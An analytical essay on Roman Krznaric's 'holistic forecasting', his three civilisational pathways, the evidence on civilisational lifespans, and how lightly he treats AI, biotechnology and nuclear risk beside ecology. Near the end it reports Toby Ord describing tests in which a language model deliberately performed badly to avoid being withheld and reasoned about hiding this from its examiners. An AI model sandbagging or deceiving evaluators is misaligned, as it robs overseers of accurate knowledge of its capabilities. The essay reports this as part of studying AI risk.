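# Roman Krznaric's holistic forecasting and his treatment of existential and technological risk

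## What is holistic forecasting?

Holistic forecasting is the social philosopher Roman Krznaric's name for sketching several pathways that civilisation as a whole could take over decades and centuries, without trying to predict which it will take. He sets it out in *The Good Ancestor* (2020), a book about how people today can act well towards future generations. According to Russell-Walling's *Living for the long term* (2021), Krznaric, an Australian, taught political science at Cambridge and then left academic life to pursue his ideas more actively. He is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian non-profit that encourages people to think on a scale of 10,000 years.

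Krznaric begins the book by complaining that almost everyone praises long-term thinking but hardly anyone can say what it is. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he recalls asking dozens of psychologists, futurists, officials and investors what it means and getting few clear answers. His own definition starts with a minimum of a hundred years. That is about the length of a long human life, so anyone planning on that scale has to imagine a world they can influence but will not live in.

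Holistic forecasting is one of Krznaric's six ways to think long-term. The other five are deep-time humility, a legacy mindset, justice between generations, "cathedral thinking" (starting projects that outlast their founders) and a transcendent goal for humanity, which for Krznaric is living well within the means of one planet. The book sets each against a driver of short-term thinking, and *Book review* (Logan, 2022) lists the pairs. Holistic forecasting is meant to counter "networked uncertainty", where events and risks depend on one another so closely that even the near future becomes hard to predict.

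Krznaric concedes in the essay that professional forecasters have a poor record, yet he proposes to look much further ahead than they do. He argues that a society with no picture of its possible long-term paths will only ever deal with crises as they hit. This reasoning works if a pathway is a different kind of thing from a prediction. His three pathways, Breakdown, Reform and Transformation, have no dates or probabilities, so the forecasters' poor record doesn't count against them, but nobody can score them afterwards either.

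### Kahn, Wack and the climate scientists

The technique is decades old. After the Second World War, the US Air Force created the think tank RAND. Military planners were then considering weapons that would take so long to develop that they needed a way to judge an enemy's capabilities decades ahead. Herman Kahn was a key member of RAND's early staff, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, and *Futures Timeline* dates his first use of scenarios to 1960. A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold, which planners compare with rival stories. Kahn's best-known scenarios dealt with nuclear war. In the 1970s, the oil company Shell adopted the method under its planner Pierre Wack to move executives away from business-as-usual projections and make them test their assumptions.

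Krznaric recounts this history in a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*. He calls Wack brilliant, but it bothers him that Wack's skill went into making Shell a more successful oil company. Much of the forecasting industry, he says, has since served companies in the same way, by working out which brand will sell and what consumers will want. He doesn't object to scenarios, which he uses himself. He wants forecasters to ask whose future they are working for, and to study civilisation instead of a market.

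Krznaric's pandemic example supports this diagnosis less well than he thinks. He recounts, warning that he may be misquoting slightly, the futurist Paul Saffo's remark that COVID-19 had exposed the failure of forecasting, because governments had ignored three decades of scenario work on epidemics. Krznaric concludes that the industry has focused too much on markets and too little on politics. But those scenarios dealt with a public danger, not a product, and governments still ignored them. Covering more public issues would not by itself have made governments listen.

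Krznaric is happier with climate science. Since the Rio and Kyoto agreements of the 1990s, researchers have had to plan for the planet as a whole, and some reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, project sea-level rise 100 or even 500 years ahead. Krznaric calls this an amazing expansion of what forecasting is about, and these projections do meet his hundred-year threshold. They can reach that far because ice sheets and oceans respond slowly and obey known physics, so a modeller can work out what a given quantity of emissions would do to sea level over centuries. But the modeller has to assume the emissions, because physics can't predict how people will behave over that time, and a forecast for a civilisation would depend mostly on how people behave.

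### The S-curve

Krznaric relies on a general pattern of growth instead of physics. He told the FUTURES Podcast that nothing grows forever, neither a forest nor your children's feet. Human and ecological systems follow the sigmoid curve, or S-curve. They start slowly, grow fast, pass an inflection point, level out and then decline. A society can jump to a new curve, but its resources and the stability of the planet still limit how far it can grow.

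Ecologists write the growth part of this pattern as the logistic equation, which Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, gives as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of whatever is growing, r is its growth rate when nothing holds it back, and K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As N rises the bracket shrinks, and each further step comes harder. Growth in absolute terms peaks when N reaches half of K, which is the inflection point, and then slows towards nothing as N approaches K. Solving the equation gives the size at any time t, with t0 as the moment of inflection:

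N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Take a ceiling of K = 100, a growth rate of r = 0.1 and an inflection at t0 = 0.

| Time t | Size N | Growth over the previous 10 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.67 | |
| −40 | 1.80 | 2.69-fold |
| −30 | 4.74 | 2.64-fold |
| −20 | 11.9 | 2.51-fold |
| −10 | 26.9 | 2.26-fold |
| 0 | 50 | 1.86-fold |
| 10 | 73.1 | 1.46-fold |
| 20 | 88.1 | 1.20-fold |

An exponential curve with the same growth rate but no ceiling grows 2.72-fold every ten units of time, while the logistic curve grows 2.69-fold between t = −50 and t = −40. The difference is about one per cent, less than the error in most economic or historical records. Even more accurate records would reveal little about where growth will stop. If the ceiling, K, were 1,000 instead of 100, a curve starting from the same size at t = −50 would reach 1.82 at t = −40 instead of 1.80.

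This helps Krznaric against opponents such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends the record of material progress since the Enlightenment. In the interview, Krznaric compares Pinker to a child who thinks a balloon can keep getting bigger without ever bursting. He is right to the extent that two centuries of growth are no evidence that a ceiling is absent, but they are also no evidence that one is near. To show that a ceiling is near, he needs measurements of the limits themselves, which he takes from the science of planetary boundaries (estimates of how much disturbance the Earth's systems can take).

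A bigger gap is that Krznaric adds a decline to the end of the S-curve, while the logistic curve levels off and never falls. In the example, N keeps rising towards 100, and a civilisation that followed it would settle into a permanent plateau, which is not a bad outcome. The decline therefore needs a separate argument, which would have to explain how N comes to exceed K. When N is above K, the bracket is negative and N shrinks, but a population that starts below K never rises above it unless something is added to the equation, such as a delay before the limits take effect or damage that lowers K.

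Krznaric's ecological case is of this second sort. Citing the Global Footprint Network, which compares human consumption with what the Earth can renew, he says that humanity uses the equivalent of 1.6 planets a year. If that is right, growth has already passed its limit and is lowering that limit further. Decline would follow from this overshoot, but not for an economy that stayed within the limit. This is his point about jumping to a different curve, though the slogan that nothing grows forever tends to obscure it.

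### Kemp's 336 years

Krznaric also bases his expectation of decline on history. He cites a finding by Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies how societies collapse, that some 90 ancient civilisations lasted an average of 336 years. He concludes that all civilisations are born, flower and die, and that ours will too unless it makes fundamental changes. *What are patterns of rise and decline?* traces this idea from Herodotus, before 400 BC, through Edward Gibbon's history of Rome to Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee in the twentieth century, all of whom described civilisations as having something like the life cycle of an organism. Kemp's average appears to give that comparison quantitative support.

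Kemp published the list in 2019, in an article for BBC Future. He counted as a civilisation any society with agriculture, several cities, military dominance in its region and a continuous political structure, according to a Wikipedia passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Duration of Civilizations*. The last condition matters most, because it ends a civilisation when its political structure breaks, even if its people, language and farms survive. The passage gives the list's range as 3000 BC to AD 600. Harper, who reanalysed the data, gives the end date as AD 1000 and counts 87 entries, from the 14 years of China's Qin dynasty to a maximum of 1,150 years, the span the passage gives for the Kushite kingdom in north-east Africa. A historian who treated China as one civilisation would record a much longer span than the Qin's 14 years. Harper's fitted curve puts the median at about 240 years,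 which is below the mean because a few very long-lived civilisations pull the mean up.

In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) calls the earlier list "still incomplete" and counts states instead of civilisations, because scholars agree on few definitions of "civilisation" and have even more trouble saying when one begins or ends. By states he means centralised institutions that coercively extract resources from the population of a territory and impose rules on it. The new dataset covers more than 440 of them, from 3100 BC to 2021. The dates are rough and follow common expert opinion. An end date may mark the breakdown of a whole society, but it may also mark Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including such well-known lost civilisations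 as the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley.

The book that followed, *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), gives nearly the same average lifespan for states, 326 years, and only 155 years for the largest, empires of more than a million square kilometres. But the number has a different meaning there, because most states did not end in societal collapse, which Kemp defines as government, economy and population failing together, quickly and for a long time. He also replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", meaning a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. People at the bottom can benefit when a Goliath falls. Kemp notes that in the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. The figure that Krznaric reads as the lifespan of a civilisation is therefore closer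 to the lifespan of a regime.

Even for ancient states, the mean lifespan of 336 years does not predict when a particular state will end. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman, whose study of 42 empires Kemp built on, found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. If the risk is constant, a mean of 336 years implies about a 26 per cent chance of ending in any given century, and an old state can expect to last as many more years as a new one. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) finds the same pattern with a time-scale of 300 years. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, 2023) finds instead that the risk climbs steeply for about two centuries after a state forms and then stays level, which gives some support to the idea that states age. It suggests environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive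 institutions as possible causes, but does not show which of these is at work.

Ciliberti's result also fits poorly with a smooth curve of rise and decline. Long-lived empires shrank over the last fifth of their existence, but short-lived ones stayed near their greatest size, and both kinds collapsed suddenly while still about as large as their own historical average.

It is harder still to apply any of this to a global industrial civilisation. Every society on the 2019 list lived off farming, and most had neighbours who could conquer them. In the computer model of Old World agrarian states described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30 per cent of states collapse from within and growing rivals annex the rest. A civilisation that covers the whole planet has no outside rival to annex it, so it cannot meet the most common end in the model. But the model's largest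 empires, which had few rivals that could threaten them, all collapsed from within.

A single state is also the wrong unit of comparison. The modern world contains 205 states by Kemp's count, and any one of them can fall without the others. A better comparison would be with whole networks of states, such as the one that linked Egypt, Mycenaean Greece and Mesopotamia in the Late Bronze Age and collapsed around 1200 BC. There have been too few of those for an average to mean much. There is also no agreed date from which to start counting. Adding 336 years to 1760, a rough date for the Industrial Revolution, puts the end of global civilisation in 2096. Starting from 1945 puts it in 2281, and starting from 1500 puts it in 1836.

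Kemp thinks the past is relevant for reasons that do not depend on the average lifespan. In *Goliath's Curse*, he argues that the modern world intensifies the features that made earlier societies prone to collapse. It captures far more energy and packs more people into cities, states rule nearly all habitable land, and about two-thirds of the world's food energy still comes from wheat, rice and maize. This is a much better argument than the lifespan figure because it relies on mechanisms that someone could check.

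It also suits Krznaric better, since he does not believe in fixed lifespans. In the same interview he rejects the view that climate change has made collapse inevitable, and says that nothing in history is inevitable until it happens. To support his "unless", he needs historical evidence that societies which changed deeply enough lasted longer. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in a University of Exeter press release that some societies came through their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. The data cannot yet support this claim, because they cover when states began and ended, and Kemp lists explaining those endings and separating real collapses from mere changes of ruler as work still to do.

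## Which futures does Krznaric set out?

Krznaric's three pathways differ in how a society responds once its growth starts to damage the systems it depends on. In his Long Now Foundation essay, a society on the Breakdown pathway keeps pursuing the twentieth-century goal of material progress, fails to respond to ecological and technological crises, and crosses tipping points beyond which its institutions collapse. He compares the result to Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, in which a father and son walk through a burnt and nearly lifeless America. He places the collapse "in the near term" but gives no more specific date.

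Krznaric considers the Reform pathway more likely. Governments respond to climate change and other crises, but piecemeal and too weakly, because they trust in "green growth" (an economy that keeps growing while its environmental damage shrinks), in a reinvented capitalism or in technology that always seems about to arrive. This only delays the fall that the Breakdown pathway describes. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, he said that regulating carbon emissions a bit, limiting the kinds of cars people drive and switching to electric ones would only be "extending our demise", by maybe a few decades or a few centuries.

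Delaying decline by a few centuries is very different from delaying it by a few decades. Three centuries would take the present system well past Krznaric's hundred-year threshold for long-term thinking, and would give about ten generations time to find better answers than this one has. He also admires a reform that did much more than postpone a problem. After the Great Stink of 1858, when raw sewage filled the Thames, Parliament passed emergency legislation and the engineer Joseph Bazalgette built London a sewer network that is still in use. This did not require replacing the economic system first. Cutting the whole world's use of resources is a much harder problem than one city's sewage, but the example makes it hard to argue that reform, by its nature, can only delay decline.

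Transformation means leaving that curve for another one. Society changes its values and institutions so deeply that it stops aiming at growth. It uses nothing faster than the Earth can regenerate it and produces no more waste than the Earth can absorb, two rules that Krznaric takes from ecological economics. His main model is Doughnut Economics, developed by his wife, the economist Kate Raworth, in which an economy has to meet everyone's needs without damaging the planet's life-supporting systems. He also counts a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment to cut emissions and create jobs, as Transformation. This is surprising because many of its supporters expect it to produce the green growth he lists under Reform.

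He thinks such a change begins with stories. He told the podcast that tinkering with tax rates won't bring it about. People first have to give up the story of perpetual growth and the belief that humans naturally think short-term, and can then build new institutions on the stories that replace them. He thinks a civil servant in Brussels can't overturn the system but can still open spaces in it where a new economy or a social movement might grow. If so, Reform can be a route to Transformation as well as an alternative to it, and a government would need some way to tell which of the two it was pursuing.

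### Signs of transformation

Krznaric believes Transformation has already begun in scattered places. Amsterdam has adopted Raworth's model for its recovery from COVID-19 and aims by 2050 to have a fully circular economy, one that reuses materials instead of throwing them away. Houdini, a Swedish clothing company, makes hiking jackets that their owners can eventually compost.

In politics, he points to citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public deliberate on an issue. One in Ireland helped bring about the referendum on abortion, and Belgium and Spain have also set them up. He expects assemblies to handle long-term risks better than politicians do, because their members don't have to win elections and are not under corporate influence. The law is changing too. New Zealand has given legal personhood to a river, Wales has a commissioner who examines legislation for its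 effects decades ahead, and in the Philippines a lawyer named Oposa sued the government on behalf of 43 children over licences to log old forest. Krznaric says Oposa's victory in 1993 established rights for future people.

Amsterdam's programme also includes getting rid of fossil-fuel cars by 2030. Krznaric offers this as a sign of Transformation, yet in the same interview he dismisses governments that want to shift to electric cars. The policies are nearly the same, but their goals differ because Amsterdam's is part of a post-growth plan. Whether a policy counts as Reform or Transformation therefore depends on what its makers intend, not on what it does. Those intentions may change with the next city council.

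None of this yet amounts to a new economy, and Krznaric responds with the example of Adam Smith. Reading the historian Tony Wrigley on energy in the English Industrial Revolution, he was astonished that Smith, in the eighteenth century, did not realise an industrial revolution was going on around him. He suggests that today's small changes may likewise look like one movement only in hindsight. The analogy shows that people can miss a transformation while they live through it, but not that they are missing one now, since many experiments that come to nothing look much the same at the time. Wrigley's history is also awkward for Krznaric because Smith and the economists who followed him expected the fixed supply of land to stall growth, and overlooked that coal had begun to lift that limit.

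### Disruptions, wildcards and extinction

Krznaric uses the term disruptions for events or inventions that give civilisation a chance to switch pathways. His examples are blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies), the Black Lives Matter movement and COVID-19. A disruption doesn't lead to Transformation by itself, and the old system can capture it, so long-term thinkers have to steer it that way.

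Krznaric quotes the economist Milton Friedman's remark that only a crisis produces real change. According to Derek Sivers's 2021 notes on *The Good Ancestor*, Friedman and his allies spent nearly half a century promoting free-market ideas in universities, think tanks, newspapers and political parties before those ideas won out in the 1980s. On this account, a crisis only creates an opportunity for change, and the people who have prepared for it decide which curve comes next.

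COVID-19 shows how hard the switch is. Krznaric hoped in 2020 that the pandemic would lead to new long-term institutions, as the Second World War had led to the World Health Organization and the welfare state. Andrew Anthony noted in his 2020 Guardian review of the book that the economic contraction had already moved Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which humanity has used up what the planet can renew in that year, from 29 July to 20 August. A year later it was back in late July, so the pandemic had reduced consumption without causing a switch to a new curve.

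A wildcard is a hard-to-foresee event or technology that could throw civilisation off any of the pathways. The category is broader than Krznaric's disruptions, which leave a society able to choose what it does next. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might remove that ability, and either could strike a civilisation that had already transformed itself.

In the essay, Krznaric gives extinction no pathway of its own. The far end of Breakdown comes closest, and *The Road* stops just short of extinction. Yet he takes the possibility seriously, since Anthony reports that he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction in the next century. (Ord's figure actually covers every existential catastrophe, including a collapse from which humanity never recovers.) Extinction differs from even a very bad Breakdown because it leaves nobody to recover, whereas people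 survived the collapses on Kemp's lists and some of them lived better afterwards. A wildcard could cause extinction on any of the three pathways.

### The Global Scenario Group

Krznaric says that experts in global risk studies and scenario planning identified the three pathways, and he claims only the names as his own. His essay does not name the experts. An obvious comparison is with the Global Scenario Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened under Paul Raskin. In *At the Crossroads We Pretended Not to See*, van Peborgh recalls that the group's report *Great Transition* unsettled his assumptions in about 2004 by describing a future that branches. The similarity is not enough to show that Krznaric drew on the report.

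The group sorted possible futures into three families with two scenarios in each.

| Family | Scenario | What happens | Closest pathway in Krznaric's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Worlds | Market Forces | Market-led growth continues and poorer countries come to resemble rich ones | None; he treats it as the start of Breakdown |
| Conventional Worlds | Policy Reform | Governments act together and meet social and environmental targets | Reform, except that his version falls short |
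| Barbarization | Breakdown | Crises escalate and institutions collapse | Breakdown |
| Barbarization | Fortress World | Elites retreat into protected enclaves and control an impoverished majority | None |
| Great Transitions | Eco-communalism | People live in small, self-reliant local economies | Transformation, in part |
| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm | A connected global civilisation changes its values and its economy | Transformation |

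The group treated business as usual (Market Forces) and collapse (Barbarization) as separate scenarios. The first could lead to the second, but anyone who claimed that it would had to argue for it. Krznaric defines Breakdown as business as usual that ends in collapse, so he never has to make that argument separately.

Something similar happens with Reform. The group first imagined a Policy Reform that succeeds, working backwards from poverty and climate targets to the measures needed to reach them, and then criticised it. It argued that governments would need enormous political will, of which it saw no sign, and that growing consumption would keep offsetting the gains from cleaner technology. It also doubted whether a crowded, acquisitive world would be worth having even if the environment survived. Events could prove the first two criticisms wrong, but Krznaric defines Reform as inadequate,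 so his scheme has no place for a reform that works.

He also has no scenario like Fortress World. He plots civilisation as a single line, which cannot show a future in which a minority lives securely and everyone else does not.

### Bendell, hope and optimism

Krznaric treats three pathways as possible, which puts him at odds with Jem Bendell, a British sustainability academic. Bendell argued in his 2018 paper *Deep Adaptation* that climate change had made the near-term collapse of society inevitable. The paper has had more than a million downloads, according to World Literature Today's *Deep Adaptation, Climate Chaos, and Radical Hope*.

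Krznaric accepts much of this. He thinks official climate projections understate the danger, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has to find a consensus among many countries, and emissions and sea levels have repeatedly reached its upper projections. But he doesn't accept that grave danger makes collapse certain. He says nobody could have predicted that an obscure sect would grow into Christianity, or that Europe would recover after the Black Death killed nearly half its people. He adds that people respond well in a crisis, as they did after Hurricane Katrina and in the mutual aid groups of the pandemic.

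This is a good reply to the claim that breakdown is inevitable, but a weak one to the claim that it is probable. Many of history's surprises have been bad, and neighbours who deliver food during a lockdown rely on farms and power stations that still work. The 2021 book that Bendell edited with Rupert Read describes breakdown as "potential, probable or inevitable", and its contributors disagree about which, so a reader can accept much of Deep Adaptation without accepting the claim of inevitability that Krznaric attacks. Krznaric also told the podcast that nothing in history can be predicted, and if that is true, he can't know that Reform will only postpone the end.

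Each man suspects the other side of denial. Sivers's notes include the charge that "survival mode" replaces denial of the climate crisis with denial that change can happen. Bendell, in *A Year of Deep Adaptation*, suggests that people who say they need hope may really want a pleasant story to spare them emotional pain, and he calls the criticisms he has heard forms of denial. Neither charge is evidence about whether collapse is coming, but the disagreement affects what people do. Luke Robert Mason, the podcast's host, worries that a society convinced of collapse will build walls around Miami instead of preventing the flood.

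Bendell's suspicion applies better to optimism than to hope as Krznaric defines it. Krznaric describes optimism as a glass-half-full attitude that people keep up despite the evidence, and he thinks it can lead to apathy. Hope, for him, means pursuing what you value even though you may well fail. It requires only that success be possible, so he can think Reform more likely than Breakdown and still work for Transformation.

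### Could anything count against the scheme?

It is hard to say what would prove Krznaric wrong. If civilisation collapses soon, that fits Breakdown. If it lasts another century without deep change, that fits Reform, in which collapse comes later. If it changes deeply and lasts, that fits Transformation. Only the collapse of a society that had given up growth and lived within its ecological limits would clearly count against him, and no industrial society has tried to live that way.

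His figure of 1.6 planets a year could make the scheme easier to test. If the figure fell to one and stayed there while the world economy kept growing, green growth would have done what he says it can't. His pessimism about Reform would look justified if the figure stayed well above one through decades of serious climate policy.

The forecasting record Krznaric cites supports him less than it seems to. According to Sivers's notes, professional forecasters did worse on average than crude rules such as "always predict no change" or the assumption that the current rate of change will continue. But Krznaric mocks Pinker for making that second assumption. It does well over short periods because most trends outlast the next year or two. It fails at turning points, which are what Krznaric cares about, and its success over short periods doesn't help him find them.

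Krznaric is also generous to forecasts he likes. In a Goodreads review of *The Good Ancestor*, Fin Moorhouse finds the book "strangely pessimistic about human ingenuity" and objects that it calls *The Limits to Growth* prophetic without mentioning anything the report got wrong. That 1972 report used a computer model to argue that growth would hit the planet's limits within a century. The Club of Rome, a think tank Krznaric now belongs to, sponsored it.

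Futurists usually answer complaints about accuracy by saying that they don't aim to predict. One told Five Books, a website where experts recommend books, that people in the field "run for the hills" at the word prediction, and quoted Gaston Berger, who founded the first futures practice in Paris, as saying that the purpose of futurism is to disturb the present. Krznaric makes a similar point about utopia in Sivers's notes. A utopia moves ten steps away for every ten steps people take towards it, but it is useful because it keeps them walking. By this standard, the pathways succeed if they make readers doubt that the present system will last.

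Krznaric can't rely wholly on this defence, because he is arguing for Transformation as well as loosening his readers' assumptions. Two of his three pathways end in collapse and the third is the programme he recommends, so anyone who accepts the forecast has already accepted his conclusion. It is legitimate to argue for Transformation this way, but the argument needs evidence that reform cannot succeed, and the pathways assume that it can't.

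The argument also depends on Transformation being achievable. Anthony largely agrees with Krznaric about the problem, but thinks his solutions are so far from how the world now works that nobody can tell whether they are "utopian dreams or workable answers". He adds that political and social restructuring on this scale has seldom gone smoothly. Krznaric's examples partly answer the objection. Citizens' assemblies exist, and researchers can compare their decisions with those of parliaments. Amsterdam will be harder to learn from, because a city can meet its own targets while importing steel, food and electronics from places that don't, which the planet as a whole cannot do.

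## How much weight do AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons get beside ecological collapse?

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike even a society that had completed its Transformation, so it matters how much attention Krznaric gives to such dangers. The architects' magazine RIBA Journal quotes his complaint in *The Good Ancestor* that people "freely dump ecological degradation, technological risk and nuclear waste" on the future. But in 2020 he said far more about ecological degradation than about the other two.

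### What he says about each technology

Goodreads' chapter list for *The Good Ancestor* includes "Ecological Civilisation" but no chapter with AI, biotechnology or weapons in its title. Krznaric's summary of the book, the Long Now Foundation's *Six Ways to Think Long Term*, has a similar balance. He mentions AI once, in the second paragraph, where he gives AI-controlled weapons as an example of a technological risk. He later refers to "deadly technologies" and "technology threats" without specifying which. He never mentions nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

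Krznaric had much more time in the FUTURES Podcast interview, but he still mentions biotechnology only in a clause about planning for "genetic engineered pandemics". He brings up bioweapons when recalling the cosmologist Martin Rees's claim that only enlightened despots could deal with such dangers. He answers at length that dictatorships have a poor record on long-term policy, but says nothing more about the weapons. He mentions nuclear war only as the subject of Kahn's scenarios in the 1960s, and waste is the only nuclear item in his list of what the present is leaving to the future.

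Krznaric says that people today have colonised the future, treating it as empty land in the way Britain treated Australia. This metaphor suits waste better than war. Carbon dioxide and radioactive waste build up and harm people who will one day exist, whereas a catastrophe that ended humanity would leave nobody to colonise.

Krznaric's longest treatment of AI comes in a passage about human enhancement. He told the FUTURES Podcast that some people hope for "super-intelligence" and for implanted chips that would give them perfect memories. In writing about AI risk, superintelligence usually means a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task and may pursue goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated such a machine as the central danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also considered brain implants as a route to superintelligence, but thought them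 an unlikely one.

Krznaric discusses superintelligence only in the sense of a chip, where the danger is that the rich will get it first. Fair access would help with that danger. It would not help if superintelligence were a machine that nobody can control, because rich and poor would both lose control.

Krznaric never describes how AI, a pathogen or a nuclear war might bring civilisation down. That is better evidence of the weight he gives these risks than the time he spends on them, because time is only a rough guide to how much someone fears a subject. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose estimate of existential risk Krznaric cites, thinks AI is a hundred times more likely than climate change to destroy humanity's future. Yet he spent about 20 minutes of a 2020 interview on climate change and ten on AI, according to the timings in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's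 potential futures*.

### What he takes from Oxford and Cambridge

Much of the research on these dangers came from two university centres. Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord also worked, until the institute closed in 2024. Krznaric draws more openly on the Cambridge centre. He uses Kemp's work there on the lifespans of civilisations, and he takes up Rees's warning that space offers no escape from Earth's problems and his idea that whatever is alive when the Sun dies will differ from us as much as we differ from bacteria.

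Krznaric leaves out most of what the Cambridge researchers say about technology. *The Era of Global Risk*, a later collection with a preface by Rees, has chapters on biosecurity, the history of research into AI's existential dangers, and military AI. All three subjects were already established at Cambridge when he was writing.

Krznaric doesn't name the Oxford researchers Bostrom or Ord in the essay or the interview, though he uses Ord's figure of one in six. In the interview transcript, he says that "Anders Thunborg" loves the idea of uploading brains and sending them into the cosmos. The name is presumably a mishearing of Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Krznaric says he loves reading about the idea too, but keeps asking how it fits with living on one planet.

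### What the one in six is made of

Ord published the estimate in *The Precipice* in March 2020, a few months before Krznaric's book came out. The total combines separate estimates for the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
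| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

The rows add up to about 19 percentage points, more than the total, partly because Ord rounded them and partly because humanity can lose its future only once. The two environmental rows come to 0.2 points, and without them the total would still be about one in six. AI and engineered pandemics account for 13.3 points, so most of the figure Krznaric quotes comes from dangers he hardly discusses.

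Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overestimated the risk from AI threefold and underestimated the risk from climate change threefold, the risk from AI would still be 11 times as great.

The evidence behind the rows varies a great deal. For natural disasters, Ord can argue from humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. He said in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that this would have been very unlikely if the risk were 1 per cent per century. The chance would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 1 in 540 million. No such record exists for a technology younger than a human lifetime. The AI row is Ord's judgement of an argument, which he called in *The Precipice* the most speculative case for a major risk in the book.

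The figure also leaves out most of what Krznaric fears. Ord counts only extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. A climate disaster that killed billions and set the survivors back 500 years would not count if they eventually rebuilt. As the AlterNet article points out, such disasters are probably far more likely than the ones Ord was estimating. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change is therefore compatible with a high chance of Krznaric's Breakdown, and nobody can use his one in six to estimate how likely Breakdown is.

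### How Ord has revised his view

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He gave no new numbers and said that none of the risks had changed much. In his view, climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them.

Two findings lowered Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change. Many of the direst forecasts assumed the highest of four standard emissions paths, and Ord said the world was clearly not on it. The actual path lay between the two lowest. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The low end of the range rose, but the drop at the high end matters more because existential risk comes mainly from extreme warming. The emissions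 finding counts against Krznaric's claim in 2020 that emissions had been systematically hitting the upper projections.

Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it. Ord's 2020 estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war was so low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with the existing arsenals to cause extinction. He expected arsenals to grow, which makes that less reassuring.

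The good news on pandemics was that researchers had developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them, and language models might help more people build a biological weapon.

Ord's view of AI has changed the most, though he has kept the same estimate of the risk. In 2020 the leading systems were agents that learned to win games by seeking a higher score, and he worried about a much more powerful agent pursuing the wrong goal. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting the next word of human writing. They had picked up much about human values from that writing and were not inherently agents, which eased his earlier worry. But the world's largest companies were now racing to build them. Governments had begun to respond, and he judged the picture mixed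 overall.

He was more worried in November 2025, when he said in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) that the case for existential risk from AI was "certainly less speculative now", though able people in the field still thought it overblown. He said companies had started to train language models by reward as well, which pushed them past the human level in mathematics and coding but made them behave like agents again. He described tests in which the research group Apollo could read a model's reasoning. When the model was told that it would not be released if it did too well on a task, it deliberately did badly and reasoned about hiding this from its examiners.

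Toby Ord has come to take the danger from AI more seriously. But in July 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, which is one of the best-known accounts of how that danger would arise.

### Why Krznaric puts ecology first

One of Krznaric's reasons is that ecological damage is already under way and scientists can measure it. He cites Johan Rockström and Will Steffen's work on planetary boundaries, and says humanity has passed the safe limits for climate change, biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and chemical pollution. Nobody can measure the distance to an AI catastrophe in this way. That is a good reason to be more confident about the ecological danger, but it doesn't show that the worst ecological outcome is worse or more likely than the worst outcome from AI.

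Another reason is that money cannot undo the damage. When governments compare costs and benefits over time, they discount the future, which Krznaric describes as compound interest in reverse. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

B / (1 + r)^t

where r is the annual discount rate. At 3.5 per cent, £100 of benefit in 50 years is worth about £18 today, and in 100 years about £3. Krznaric says that governments in effect ignore anything more than 50 years away, which exaggerates, but at a century he is nearly right. Economists defend the practice on the ground that future people will be richer. He replies that no amount of money can reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet.

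This is a good reply, and it applies to any irreversible loss, most of all to extinction, because nobody would be left to be richer. But Krznaric uses it only for what he calls "these particularly ecological risks".

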